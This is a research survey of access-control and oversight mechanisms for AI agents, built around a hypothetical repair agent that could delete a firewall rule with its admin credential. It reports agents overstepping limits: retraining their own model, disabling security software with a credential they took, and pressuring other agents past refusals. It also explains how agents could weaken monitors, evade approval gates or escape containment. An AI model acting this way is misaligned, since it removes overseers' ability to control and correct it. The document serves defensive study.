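The user who authorises the agent sets this ceiling as a set of permitted effects. The user also sets the agent's starting authority and lists the kinds of change to the agent or its task that the authorisation may survive. After that:

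active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The agent's authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only if the evidence meets conditions that the user set, and only up to a ceiling. Raising the ceiling requires a new authorisation from the user. Progent, a system for restricting agents' tool calls, similarly requires approval before a policy widens.

The guarantee is that every effect the agent produces lies within a ceiling that some user set. The main argument is a chain of inclusions:

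actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

The first inclusion holds only if a tool has no effects beyond those the monitor attributes to it. The second follows from the monitor's check, and the third follows from the formula for active authority. The proof also assumes that the monitor observes every protected effect, that delegation only narrows authority, and that the agent cannot modify the monitor.

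Zhang and Zhang show how the guarantee fails if the monitor's information is out of date. In their example, an agent may run tests but may not use the network. Its software then loads a new network tool without informing the monitor. The agent runs a test whose results now go to an outside server, and the monitor approves it as an ordinary local test. The monitor applies its rule correctly each time, but there is no limit to how many forbidden actions it can approve this way.

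A monitor cannot work out exactly what an agent could achieve by combining its permitted actions. If the agent can run programs, the question is undecidable, like the one Harrison and colleagues studied. The monitor therefore has to overestimate what the agent can do, and will sometimes block harmless work.

If the agent changes in a way the user did not allow for, the monitor suspends the authorisation before the next protected action, even if the agent's permissions stay the same. For example, the agent might keep its permissions but switch to another company's model, which the user did not authorise. Moving to a new stage of the task, such as from testing code to publishing it, can also count as a change.

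The theorem no longer applies if the agent's ordinary authority lets it weaken the monitor, because one of the theorem's assumptions is then false. Zhang and Zhang therefore want changes to the sandbox, the approval policy or the logs to go through a higher authority outside the agent's ceiling. In effect, they treat R's ability to edit its own security policy as a design flaw, whether or not R ever uses it.

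Evidence of good performance also has limited value for security. R could build a record of successful repairs by handling easy faults, and a company could reasonably use that record to decide how much freedom to give R. But if R can produce the evidence itself, the company has to assume that a compromised R could reach the ceiling. A tighter guarantee needs evidence that R cannot create, such as a person's signature or an independent evaluation. The paper presents a formal model and no measurements.

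### Credentials tied to the agent's configuration

A simpler approach is to revoke the agent's credential when the agent changes. Surapani and colleagues list changes to the prompt or model among the events that should trigger revocation. They also argue that new tools, changed tool descriptions and new sub-agents should need fresh approval, since any of these can expand what the agent can do without a change to its code.

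A company could automate this with a digest, a short code computed from data that in practice changes if any part of the data changes. When someone authorises the agent, the credential service computes a digest of its configuration and ties the credential to it. Each later request must then pass an extra test:

digest(current configuration) = digest(authorised configuration)

If R edits its settings file, the two digests no longer match, and R needs a new authorisation before it can use the credential again. R can still make the edit, but the digest stops it from benefiting. Software outside R's control has to compute the digest, because otherwise R could report the old value.

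The hard decision is what the digest should cover. Zhang and Zhang note that a digest of the agent's complete state detects every change but rejects many harmless ones. If the digest covers R's memory, R loses its credential whenever it saves a note, but if memory is left out, an attacker can plant a lasting instruction there without affecting the credential. A digest of the tool list alone misses changes to prompts, memory, delegation and enforcement. Even a complete local digest can miss a change on someone else's server, such as when a model provider replaces a model but keeps its name.

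### Authority that depends on current conditions

A digest also misses changes in the agent's surroundings. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's authority depends on up-to-date evidence that the agent can use it safely. As in the fixed-ceiling model, a person or organisation sets an upper limit, and the system then determines how much of that authority the current evidence justifies.

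Evidence for an agent's authority has to be both valid and applicable. A test report on a trading agent may be genuine but cover only calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, the report no longer applies, and the system might reduce the agent's trading limit or restrict it to making recommendations, even though the agent's model, tools and credentials have not changed. If new evidence later supports more authority, the system can restore it.

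The system gives each version of the agent's authority a number, called an epoch. Suppose the system approves a trade in epoch 41 and queues it. The market then changes, the agent's limit falls, and epoch 42 begins. When the trade is due to execute, the system rejects it because it was approved in epoch 41. Without this check, the agent could act on an approval that was correct when given but is now out of date.

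This approach can respond to far more kinds of change than a digest can, and it can ignore changes to the agent that do not matter. But someone has to record which evidence depends on which conditions. If nobody records that the test report assumes calm markets, a market crash will not reduce the agent's authority. Shajari tested the system on scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker, and describes the results as evidence about one implementation in one field.

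### Which models would refuse R's edit

On the night of the failed backup, the result depends mostly on what the company wrote down beforehand:

| Model | The firewall refuses or never receives R's edit if | R's edit succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| ClawLess | The policy forbids R to connect to the firewall's interface | R may connect, because reading a rule and deleting one both involve sending a request |
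| Bounded Agents | The session's scope or declared task leaves out firewall edits | Both include firewall edits and the edit needs no further approval |
| Fixed ceiling | The ceiling leaves out firewall edits, or the authorisation ends when R moves from diagnosis to making changes | The company set the ceiling for network repairs and allowed for that move |
| Configuration digest | R has already changed its own configuration | R's configuration is the same as when the company authorised it |
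| Continuous authorisation | The system has a recorded reason to reduce R's authority, such as a security incident | No recorded condition has changed |

Muruaga's model comes closest to supplying the information that the firewall lacks. Whoever starts the session declares the task, and R cannot alter the declaration. The company could allow changes to the backup system and explicitly forbid changes to the firewall, and the prohibition would override R's other permissions. This works only in the model's strict mode, because a more lenient setting logs a warning but lets the action proceed. The company could also rate firewall edits as high-impact, and the gateway would then require a single-use approval for the exact edit.

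The composition theorem does not help here, because deleting the rule is a single action. Forbidding the combination of editing the firewall and transferring customer data would not help either. The database server starts the nightly backup by itself, so only the edit would pass through R's gateway.

The guarantee is also narrow, because it requires every effect to lie within some user's ceiling, but not necessarily R's. If P, the permissions agent, restores R's firewall permission, the fixed ceiling still stops R, because only a user can raise it. But if R persuades P to delete the rule, and P's own ceiling allows this, the deletion doesn't violate the guarantee. In Muruaga's model, P would receive only part of R's authority if the gateway handled the request as a delegation, but a message in a shared channel might never reach the gateway.

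### The policy as written

Zhou and Zhang separate two obligations that are easy to confuse. The policy has to express what the user permits, and the system has to enforce that policy. They state the second as a condition:

effects the controls allow, in the policy's terms ⊆ effects the policy permits

In one example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. The mail service would accept this credential and deliver the summary to Bob as well. A proof about the policy would still be correct, but the credential omits the policy's restriction. Software can automatically check that credentials preserve such restrictions if the rules are simple enough, the tool descriptions cover every possible effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls.

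No such check exists for the first obligation. Muruaga's coverage score for the list of forbidden combinations measures only the share of listed outcomes that the restrictions address, so a company can score 100% even if it left the outcome that matters off its list. Zhang and Zhang give no general method for choosing a ceiling, and note that a high one weakens the guarantee while a low one interrupts useful work. If R's company sets the ceiling high enough to allow network repairs, R can delete the security team's rule tonight without violating the theorem.

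## Experiments on agents and on technical enforcement

Formal models cannot predict whether a real agent in R's position would delete the firewall rule, or how well a control would work against such an agent. The ideal experiment would give an agent an admin credential and an ordinary task that a rule obstructs, then compare how often it removed the rule with no defence and with a sandbox or a delegation gate. We know of no published experiment of this kind. Researchers have tested parts of it, using agents that could retrain their own model, agents that met an obstacle, and enforcement software that attackers tried to bypass.

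### Agents that replaced their own model

In September 2026 Irregular, an AI security lab, reported that a coding agent had changed the model it ran on without an attacker's involvement. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes the set-up. The agent ran on Qwen, Alibaba's downloadable model, and maintained an AI application that translated ordinary questions into "kelp", a query language Irregular had invented. Irregular told the agent that users kept getting wrong answers to kelp queries and asked it to make sure the application could handle them. It also gave the agent full shell access, so the agent could run commands on the machine.

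The agent fine-tuned the application's model (trained it further on new examples) and deployed the new version, although it could have changed the application's code instead. The agent ran on the same model, so it also replaced its own model.

The prompt matters in interpreting this result, because an instruction to make sure that something works sets a goal without limiting the means. No model could have learned kelp before the test, so retraining was a sensible way to correct the answers, and the mention of full shell access may have suggested that the agent was free to do it. A human engineer might have chosen the same repair. The test is good evidence that an agent may change itself as a side effect of ordinary work, but not that it would break a rule to do so. TechRadar gives neither the version of Qwen nor the number of runs, so its account can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

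In another test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about a list of fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent retrained the model and removed the restriction. This is closer to R's case, although Irregular had more or less asked for fewer refusals. The restriction was also a trained habit of the model. As with a prompt instruction, no outside software enforced it. Full shell access probably gave the agent about as much power over the application as an admin credential would, but neither test included a machine-enforced policy that the agent could change.

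Irregular also hid six invented values in the training data, including an API key, an email address and a home address. The retrained model could reproduce those three. File rules could therefore stop protecting a company's secret if an agent trains a model on the file, because the model then contains the secret too.

A configuration digest would have caught the switch if it covered the model.

### Agents that change gradually, or by design

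An agent can also change without replacing its model. In 2025, researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Princeton University and four other institutions studied agents that learn from their own work. They used the word "misevolution" for a decline in safety that comes from this learning and needs no attacker. MEXC News' *Self-Evolving AI Agents Can ‘Unlearn’ Safety, Study Warns* reports the result for a coding agent that began to draw on its own memory:

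| | Before using memory | After using memory |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful prompts | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |

If both rates cover the same prompts, the agent neither refused nor caused the harm in the remaining quarter of cases. The fall in refusals therefore overstates the rise in harm.

Two simple measures helped. The agent refused more often when the researchers taught it to treat its memories as references instead of orders, and safety checks on new tools reduced the number of vulnerabilities. According to MEXC News, neither measure restored the agent's original behaviour. The results come from 2025 agents and are a poor guide to current ones unless they are replicated.

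The coding agent's memory changed, but its permissions did not, and the test did not involve an admin credential. A month of such drift would not itself change R's firewall, but it might make R more willing to delete the rule. It could also affect a delegation gate that uses a model to decide. If that model remembers its past approvals, a long run of harmless requests might make it less careful with the next one.

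Some developers build agents to edit their own harness. tianpan.co's *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (2026) describes the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), in which one agent studies the mistakes of earlier versions and writes improvements. SICA replaced a file editor that overwrote whole files with one that changed only the relevant lines. By its ninth version, it had added a tool for navigating large programs. Live-SWE-agent goes further and adds tools to its own software during a task.

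These are changes to tools, not to permissions, but an agent that depends on making them could not work under the simplest defence, which is to make the whole harness read-only. A company would have to keep the security policy and its enforcement in a separate place, as Microsoft did with its redesigned repair agent, and let the agent edit only the rest.

### Agents that met an obstacle

Irregular also ran the experiment closest to R's case, and both involve a backup server. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, the lab simulated a fictional company's network and gave agents three routine jobs: finding documents, looking after the backup server and drafting social media posts. The agents ran on standard frontier models, and their prompts did not mention security or hacking.

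On the backup server, security software blocked a download, and the agent switched the software off with an administrator credential that nobody had given it for the task. This amounts to modifying the policy, although the agent removed the enforcement instead of editing a rule. The main difference from R is that the agent first had to obtain a credential. R already holds one, so its edit would take fewer steps and leave fewer signs of wrongdoing. An agent that will take a credential to get past a block would presumably also use one it had been given, though Irregular did not test that.

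Irregular reports offensive behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs" but its summary does not give the fraction. It identifies four causes and expects that there are others:

- **General tools.** The agents could run commands or write and execute code with few limits.
- **Encouragement to persist.** Common prompt phrases tell an agent that a task is urgent, or that it should analyse an error and find a way to proceed.
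- **Obstacles.** Most employees stop when a system denies them access, but the agents often treated a refusal as a problem to investigate.
- **Pressure between agents.** Two agents that could not finish a job sometimes pushed each other towards more extreme methods.

A company could easily remove the encouraging phrases from R's prompt, and probably should. But developers include these phrases because they help agents finish their work, and even without them R might still look for a way past the firewall.

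An agent that delegates a task can pressure its helper into breaking security rules. In the document scenario, the original request to find a document was harmless, but the lead agent would not accept "access denied" as a reason for failure and kept sending its helper back until the helper broke into the system. A gate that judged each message separately might have let all of them through.

In the social media scenario, one agent wrote posts and another reviewed them. The reviewer at first refused to approve a post that contained login details. The writer replied that management had approved the content and that failing to complete the task would cost the company money, and the reviewer gave in. Unlike the other two scenarios, this one had an attacker, a malicious user who asked for the post, but the user did not tell the writer how to persuade the reviewer.

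This suggests a risk in letting a model make the decisions at a delegation gate. If P's gate accepts R's word that the engineer has approved a firewall change, R may be able to get a change through that the engineer never approved. The gate needs to check the approval in a record that R cannot write to. Irregular did not repeat the scenarios with a sandbox or a delegation gate in place, so its results do not show how much either would have helped.

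In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026), twenty researchers interacted for two weeks with six agents that had email accounts, persistent file storage and unrestricted shell access. Some researchers made ordinary requests while others looked for weaknesses. The study lists ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. Unrestricted shell access may have let the agents change some of their own settings, but the number of vulnerabilities doesn't measure how often agents changed their security policy. It is also hard to know what the agents would have done if nobody had been probing them for weaknesses.

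### How Progent restricts tool calls

Since agents sometimes remove obstacles, it matters whether software outside the model can stop them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, which they revised in 2026, describe a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, either allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the values that the agent passes to it. For R's backup task, a simplified policy might be:

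```
allow read_log         when log = "backup"
allow test_connection  when target = "storage-server"
allow restart_backup
```

When R makes a call, Progent first looks for a rule that forbids it. If none applies, Progent looks for a rule that allows the call, and blocks the call if there isn't one. This check doesn't use a model, so R has no model to persuade.

By default, Progent then tells the agent why it blocked the call and asks it to try other tools and continue with the task. This helps an agent recover from an honest mistake, but it also encourages the agent to persist, which is one of the causes that Irregular identified. R might respond by asking P for help, so the default message is safe only if the company has also controlled that route. The company can instead set Progent to stop the agent or ask the user what to do, which would be better for a blocked firewall edit.

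Writing a policy by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes it from the user's request. It does this before the agent has read anything that an attacker could have altered. The agent may later discover that it needs more access, and Progent handles this in three stages:

1. A model decides whether the latest tool call might justify a new policy. It sees the call but not the result, which could contain planted instructions.
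2. If the answer is yes, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. A solver compares the new policy with the old one.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows, and let P′ be the proposed policy. The update is a narrowing if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies a narrowing automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval. Progent tells them apart with z3, the solver ClawLess also uses. For each tool, z3 checks whether P accepts every set of values that P′ accepts. If P rejects any of them for any tool, the update is an expansion.

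| Proposed change to R's policy | Result | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| Limit log reading to last night's entries | Narrowing | Applies it |
| Allow R to delete the firewall rule | Expansion | Waits for approval |
| Remove log reading and allow R to read firewall rules | Expansion, because R gains something it could not do before | Waits for approval |

The operator can set Progent to accept every expansion of the permitted calls, refuse every expansion, decide tool by tool, or ask a person. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink, a guarantee similar to that of the fixed ceiling.

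An organisation can also write permanent rules that override the policy for any one task. If the company permanently forbade R from editing the firewall, the ban would be a permission ceiling that no model-written update could lift.

### What Progent's results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent. In both, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, powered the agents and wrote the policies in the main tests. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

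| Test | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, with no policy updates after the start | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, with a careful person reviewing policies | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent | 6.8% | 0.5% |

Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Shi and colleagues chart these completion rates without stating the percentages, and mention a marginal drop for some models when there was no attack. Progent also kept attack success on AgentDojo below 5% with each of the other models that wrote the policies.

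In the main tests, the approver accepted every expansion, a setting the researchers chose to represent a careless user. The approval requirement therefore does not explain these results. The 1.0% measures how well a model can write narrow policies when nobody checks its decisions to widen them.

The policy written at the start cut attack success on AgentDojo by 37.4 percentage points, about 96% of the total reduction. This is encouraging for R's company, because the engineer's request is available before R reads any log or ticket. However, this approach works only if the task's needs are clear from the request, as they are in "Email Alice the summary" but not in "fix the backup".

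Refusing every expansion gave slightly better security than accepting them all. Careful human review did best, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject an attacker's address, which is enough to stop most of the attacks in the test. Whether real people behave this way is a question for studies of human approval.

Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few requests to consider. AgentDojo's tasks involve email, travel, banking and workplace messages, where the request often makes the goal clear. R's company will probably see a higher share of expansions, because a repair agent learns what is wrong as it works, and each discovery may require access that nobody foresaw.

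The attacks that still succeeded on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Hand-written rules that specified which tools to trust reduced attack success to zero. A company that installs tools from several suppliers may need to keep a list of trusted tools instead of relying on a model to recognise them.

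### Attacks on the policy updates

Progent's closest test to a policy-modifying action is a set of attacks on its update process. The attacker planted text to make the model propose a policy that allowed the attacker's action, and the approver again accepted everything. Attack success rose only slightly. But this test involved an attacker, and the agents had no admin credential for editing the policy directly.

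*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises the update process for relying on a language model to ignore malicious instructions. If the model fails, it may relax the restrictions that should contain the attack. The criticism seems to concern an earlier version of Progent that lacked the solver. The solver prevents a mistaken expansion from taking effect unnoticed, but the criticism still applies if the operator has told Progent to accept every expansion.

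R's edit shows a different limit. Shi and colleagues do not claim that Progent stops harm an agent can do with the permissions its task needs, so they left out two AgentDojo attacks that steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. If the engineer asks R to remove whatever is blocking the backup, the first policy might well allow firewall edits. R could then delete the security team's rule without expanding the policy or getting approval. If the first policy leaves firewall edits out, Progent will block the deletion and send any request for more access to the approver, who must make the difficult decision about whether to allow it.

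Progent's protection also depends on where it runs. A developer can build it into the agent's own software, where it can control the agent's built-in tools. But if R can run shell commands in the same environment, R may be able to change the checker, which is the problem Microsoft had with its original design. Progent can also run as a proxy between the agent and its outside tools. This is easier to add to an existing product, but calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through the proxy.

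Even a well-protected proxy receives only a tool's name and the values the agent passes to it. A tool called "repair connection" might edit a firewall rule without mentioning firewalls in its description. Zhou and Zhang discuss systems that check closer to what a tool actually does. AgentBound confines the processes that run MCP tools. ZTAC identifies the object an operation will reach before authorising it, then checks during use that the operation reaches that object. For R, the object would be the firewall rule, whatever the tool was called.

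Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a group of agents, with a coordinator and six specialists for jobs such as banking and email. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. All the agents worked for the same user, so one policy covered the whole group. Progent therefore checked what left the group but not what one agent asked another to do. R and P have different permissions and may serve different people. The researchers suggest a separate policy for each agent in such cases, but they did not try this in the group test.

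### Penetration tests of two proprietary systems

Benchmarks contain attacks that someone has already written, while in a penetration test security specialists look for whatever weaknesses a real system has. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, May 2026) describes two such tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025. The researchers wanted to know whether companies' own agent products, which usually go through stricter reviews, had the same weaknesses as open-source agents.

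One product helped developers fix software stored on GitHub. When a developer tagged a bug report, one group of agents found the faulty code, and another could write a repair for the developer to review. The team had access to the service's code and tested a copy of the service in an isolated environment.

The testers found that an outsider who could only post a bug report could influence the repair the agents proposed and run their own commands on the computers that hosted the agents. From there, the testers reached internal storage containing copies of other repositories that used the service.

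The product had three defences, and each rested on a mistaken assumption:

| Defence | What the developers assumed | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| A person had to tag the bug report | The person had consented to anything the agents did | The person could not see everything that the agents read |
| A list of permitted and forbidden commands | Permitted commands were harmless | Some permitted commands could be used to run others |
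| Existing cloud security and monitoring | Protection that suited ordinary software would suit agents | The monitoring did not flag the attack, because it came from a trusted internal service |

In the last row, as in R's edit, a valid account makes a permitted change and the log shows nothing unusual. A company that looks only for outsiders or failed logins will miss both.

The other product let customers design and publish their own agents, which could run Python code, and add tools that also ran code. The testers found that they could run system commands inside the container. The container placed no limits on outgoing connections, filtered few system calls and held sensitive material left over from when it was built. Some data also remained in storage after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to see another's data.

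During this test, the model recognised that a piece of code might be unsafe but ran it anyway. A debugging feature also let users run tools without involving the model, so no amount of training the model to refuse could have protected that route.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted. They would run it under an account with few permissions, enforce restrictions through the kernel and allow connections only to approved destinations. They recommend basing access decisions on the user, the resource and the current task, because a fixed role is too broad for an agent whose actions depend on what it reads. They also recommend checking the agent's inputs and outputs, and recording its reasoning and tool calls so that investigators can work out why it acted.

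The findings support these recommendations but do not measure how well the recommendations work. Both products had poor isolation when the team tested them, and the paper does not report a retest after repairs. Two products are also too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are. The testers looked for ways in from outside, so they did not examine whether an agent with an admin credential would change its own policy during ordinary work.

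The paper comes closer to that problem in its review of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, based on its code in February 2026. OpenClaw usually runs with its user's permissions, can access its own program and settings, and by default keeps its main session outside any sandbox. In theory, instructions planted in something it reads could lead it to switch off its own security features. Eykholt and colleagues attribute this to letting the agent act as the user, so an ordinary software update would not fix it. They inferred this from the design and ran no experiment.

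OpenClaw offers sandboxes and many lists of permitted actions. The lists apply separately to the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules about which one takes priority. A user can easily write a valid policy that does not mean what they intended, and an automatic audit may not detect the mistake. No formal check covers the obligation to make the policy match the user's intent, and adding more detailed controls can make that obligation harder to meet.

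Good isolation also has limits against very capable models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that several evaluations in 2026 had effects outside the test environment, in one case because agents found a way out of containment and in others because testers had left the agents connected to the internet. These cases differ too much to show whether one type of sandbox is better than another.

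### Testing delegation controls

Progent and sandboxes both control what an agent does with its own tools. SAGA, CAPMAS and AIP, three systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, instead control how authority passes between agents.

SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from permission to make a particular request. The company could let R ask P about the state of its account but refuse a request for new permissions. A network rule can usually only allow or block R's contact with P.

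CAPMAS selects the permissions for a delegated task according to the task's meaning, then puts them in a macaroon that later agents can narrow but not widen. The macaroon enforces these limits reliably, but the selection is less reliable because a system that compares meanings might classify firewall rules as closely related to restoring a backup connection.

AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to a specific call. If R delegates the reading of one backup log, the helper cannot reuse that credential to read a customer file. A credential for a single call allows fewer mistakes than a scope such as "repair the backup", but someone or something has to authorise each call.

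The company could try all three against R's request to P:

| System | What a test might establish | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SAGA | Whether R can make a request that the company has refused | R words the request so that it looks like a permitted one |
| CAPMAS | Whether any agent can widen its token | The original scope already includes firewall edits |
| AIP | Whether an agent can use a credential for a different call | P ignores the credential and uses its own authority |

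A useful test would include R's plain message in the shared channel and check whether the permission service rejects P's grant when no valid delegation comes with it. It would also need a run in which R uses its own admin credential, since none of the three mechanisms limits authority that an agent already has. A test that used only forged or altered tokens would measure just the cryptography, which is probably the most dependable part.

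Overhead is also worth measuring, but even a fairly slow automatic check would take far less time than human approval. If each check took 50 milliseconds, the tree of 84 delegations described earlier would need about four seconds of checking in total, compared with 84 minutes of human review.

Zhou and Zhang also describe SUDP, which may suit P better because it controls the use of a credential as well as its transfer. A separate custodian holds the credential. When a user approves an operation, SUDP ties the approval to a standard description of that exact operation, and the custodian carries out only an operation that matches it. P could then prepare a change to R's permissions but could not make it alone. If the engineer approved access to the backup log, the custodian would refuse to grant access to the firewall, however reasonable P found R's message.

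## Studies of human approval

When R's firewall edit goes to a person for approval, the gate works only if that person rejects it when they should. In experiments from 2026, people stopped between 14% and 76% of the requests they should have stopped. None of these experiments tested an administrator reviewing a change to security policy, so R's company has to extrapolate from similar cases.

### How often people say yes

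Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. Anthropic does not state the number of prompts or the period, so the difference may not mean that users became less careful.

A high acceptance rate is compatible with careful review, because most requests are harmless. If five requests in a thousand are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of all requests, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. The rate at which users reject Claude's plans, 39%, is more informative. Some of those rejections are probably a matter of taste, but people evidently read the plans. A company might therefore get a better decision on a firewall change by presenting it as a plan than by including it in a stream of commands.

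Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

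People's accounts of how carefully they read permission requests vary. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved by default. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

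### How often people stop a bad request

Researchers can measure detection only if they know in advance which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

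Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading bank transactions. One group decided on every action individually.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. For example, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with data the user had said not to share. Four groups of 20 saw the requests with different amounts of supporting information.

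| Study | Reviewers | Bad requests stopped | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, every action reviewed | 34 people without a software background | 59.6% | About 8 seconds on average |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 45.0% | 16.3 seconds (median) |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log of events | 20 volunteers | 67.5% | 38.6 seconds (median) |
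| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 20 volunteers | 75.8% | 33.2 seconds (median) |

Anthropic's testers probably did worst partly because they saw only one bad request and were not working on their own code. In the other two experiments, people met a bad request every second or third time, so they had good reason to keep looking. A security team would care more about its own firewall, but bad requests will be rare in R's company, so its reviewers may do worse than the 60% or 76% in the table. Anthropic's result also supports a change that Anthropic wanted to make.

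The studies also define a bad request differently. Yan counted every action outside the assigned task as bad, although participants may have welcomed some of them. In the group that reviewed everything, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let the agent read private messages. R's firewall edit could easily seem similar to the phone call, since it would help with the job the engineer assigned.

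People may not notice that they are providing weak protection. Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control under all three permission systems tested, including the one that stopped the least overreach.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

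Longer-term evidence comes from GitHub, where people review code changes that agents propose. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

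The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra trust, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality. They think habit is the better explanation because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may point to a growing backlog. For R's company, a hundred sensible repairs would be a good reason to trust R's next routine repair, but not necessarily its request to remove a security rule.

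Research on older kinds of warnings found similar problems. Hossain and colleagues cite studies in which few Android users noticed or understood permission screens, and people accepted consent boxes that resembled familiar ones. Work on browser warnings found that design made a large difference. Repetition and good design probably matter for agents' approval requests too.

Older permission screens usually covered a fixed kind of access, such as access to a phone's location. An agent can write a new command every time, and the facts needed to judge it may have appeared several steps earlier. A reviewer can therefore read a request carefully and still be unable to tell whether it is safe, so reminding people to concentrate will not be enough.

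*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. R's company could occasionally submit a fake request to open the firewall, as long as approving it changes nothing.

### Fewer prompts

Sandboxing can remove many approval requests, because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits can run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing for Claude Code, and Anthropic says it cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The figure does not measure harmful actions, and Anthropic does not say how many prompts or users it covers.

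Some of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to approval requests when the agent worked in a sandbox. That makes sense if the action affects only the sandbox, but not if it edits R's firewall, so the approval prompt should make clear whether the action affects anything outside the sandbox.

Standing rules can also reduce interruptions, but participants who set them in Yan's study stopped only 39.6% of the overreach. This group of 35 chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action before the day began, and saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. An "ask" rule leaves the decision for later, when a helpful-looking request may be hard to refuse.

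Every private-data action in the simulation was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task. The participants could not know this when they wrote their rules, and only 10 of the 35 chose "never". R's company, however, knows more about its own firewall. If R should never remove the security team's rules, a permission ceiling is safer than a prompt.

Another approach is to predict what the user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to make 20 decisions each about whether an assistant could share their data. A model then predicted these decisions with 85.1% accuracy overall and 94.4% accuracy on its high-confidence predictions.

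Accuracy here means agreement with the user, who may be wrong. Participants shared data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed that the assistant needed it, and refused 62.5% of the time when they recognised that it was unnecessary. A model that copies these choices will also over-share. This is a bigger problem for a firewall than for personal data, because a user's preferences do not determine whether a connection is safe.

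*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds the same trade-off in the products it surveys. They reduce prompts either by letting more actions run unchecked or by relying on a correctly configured sandbox. *Options, Not Clicks* tries to ease this trade-off by limiting each "Always Allow" to a boundary, such as a particular resource. That would help with R's log reading, but it is hard to think of a safe boundary for "always allow firewall deletions".

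### Automatic reviewers

Anthropic's earlier account gives error rates for the model that makes auto mode's decisions, on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Let 17% through |
| Invented attempts to steal data | 1,000 | Let 5.7% through |

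The overeager actions are closest to R's edit, but 17% of 52 is only about nine cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

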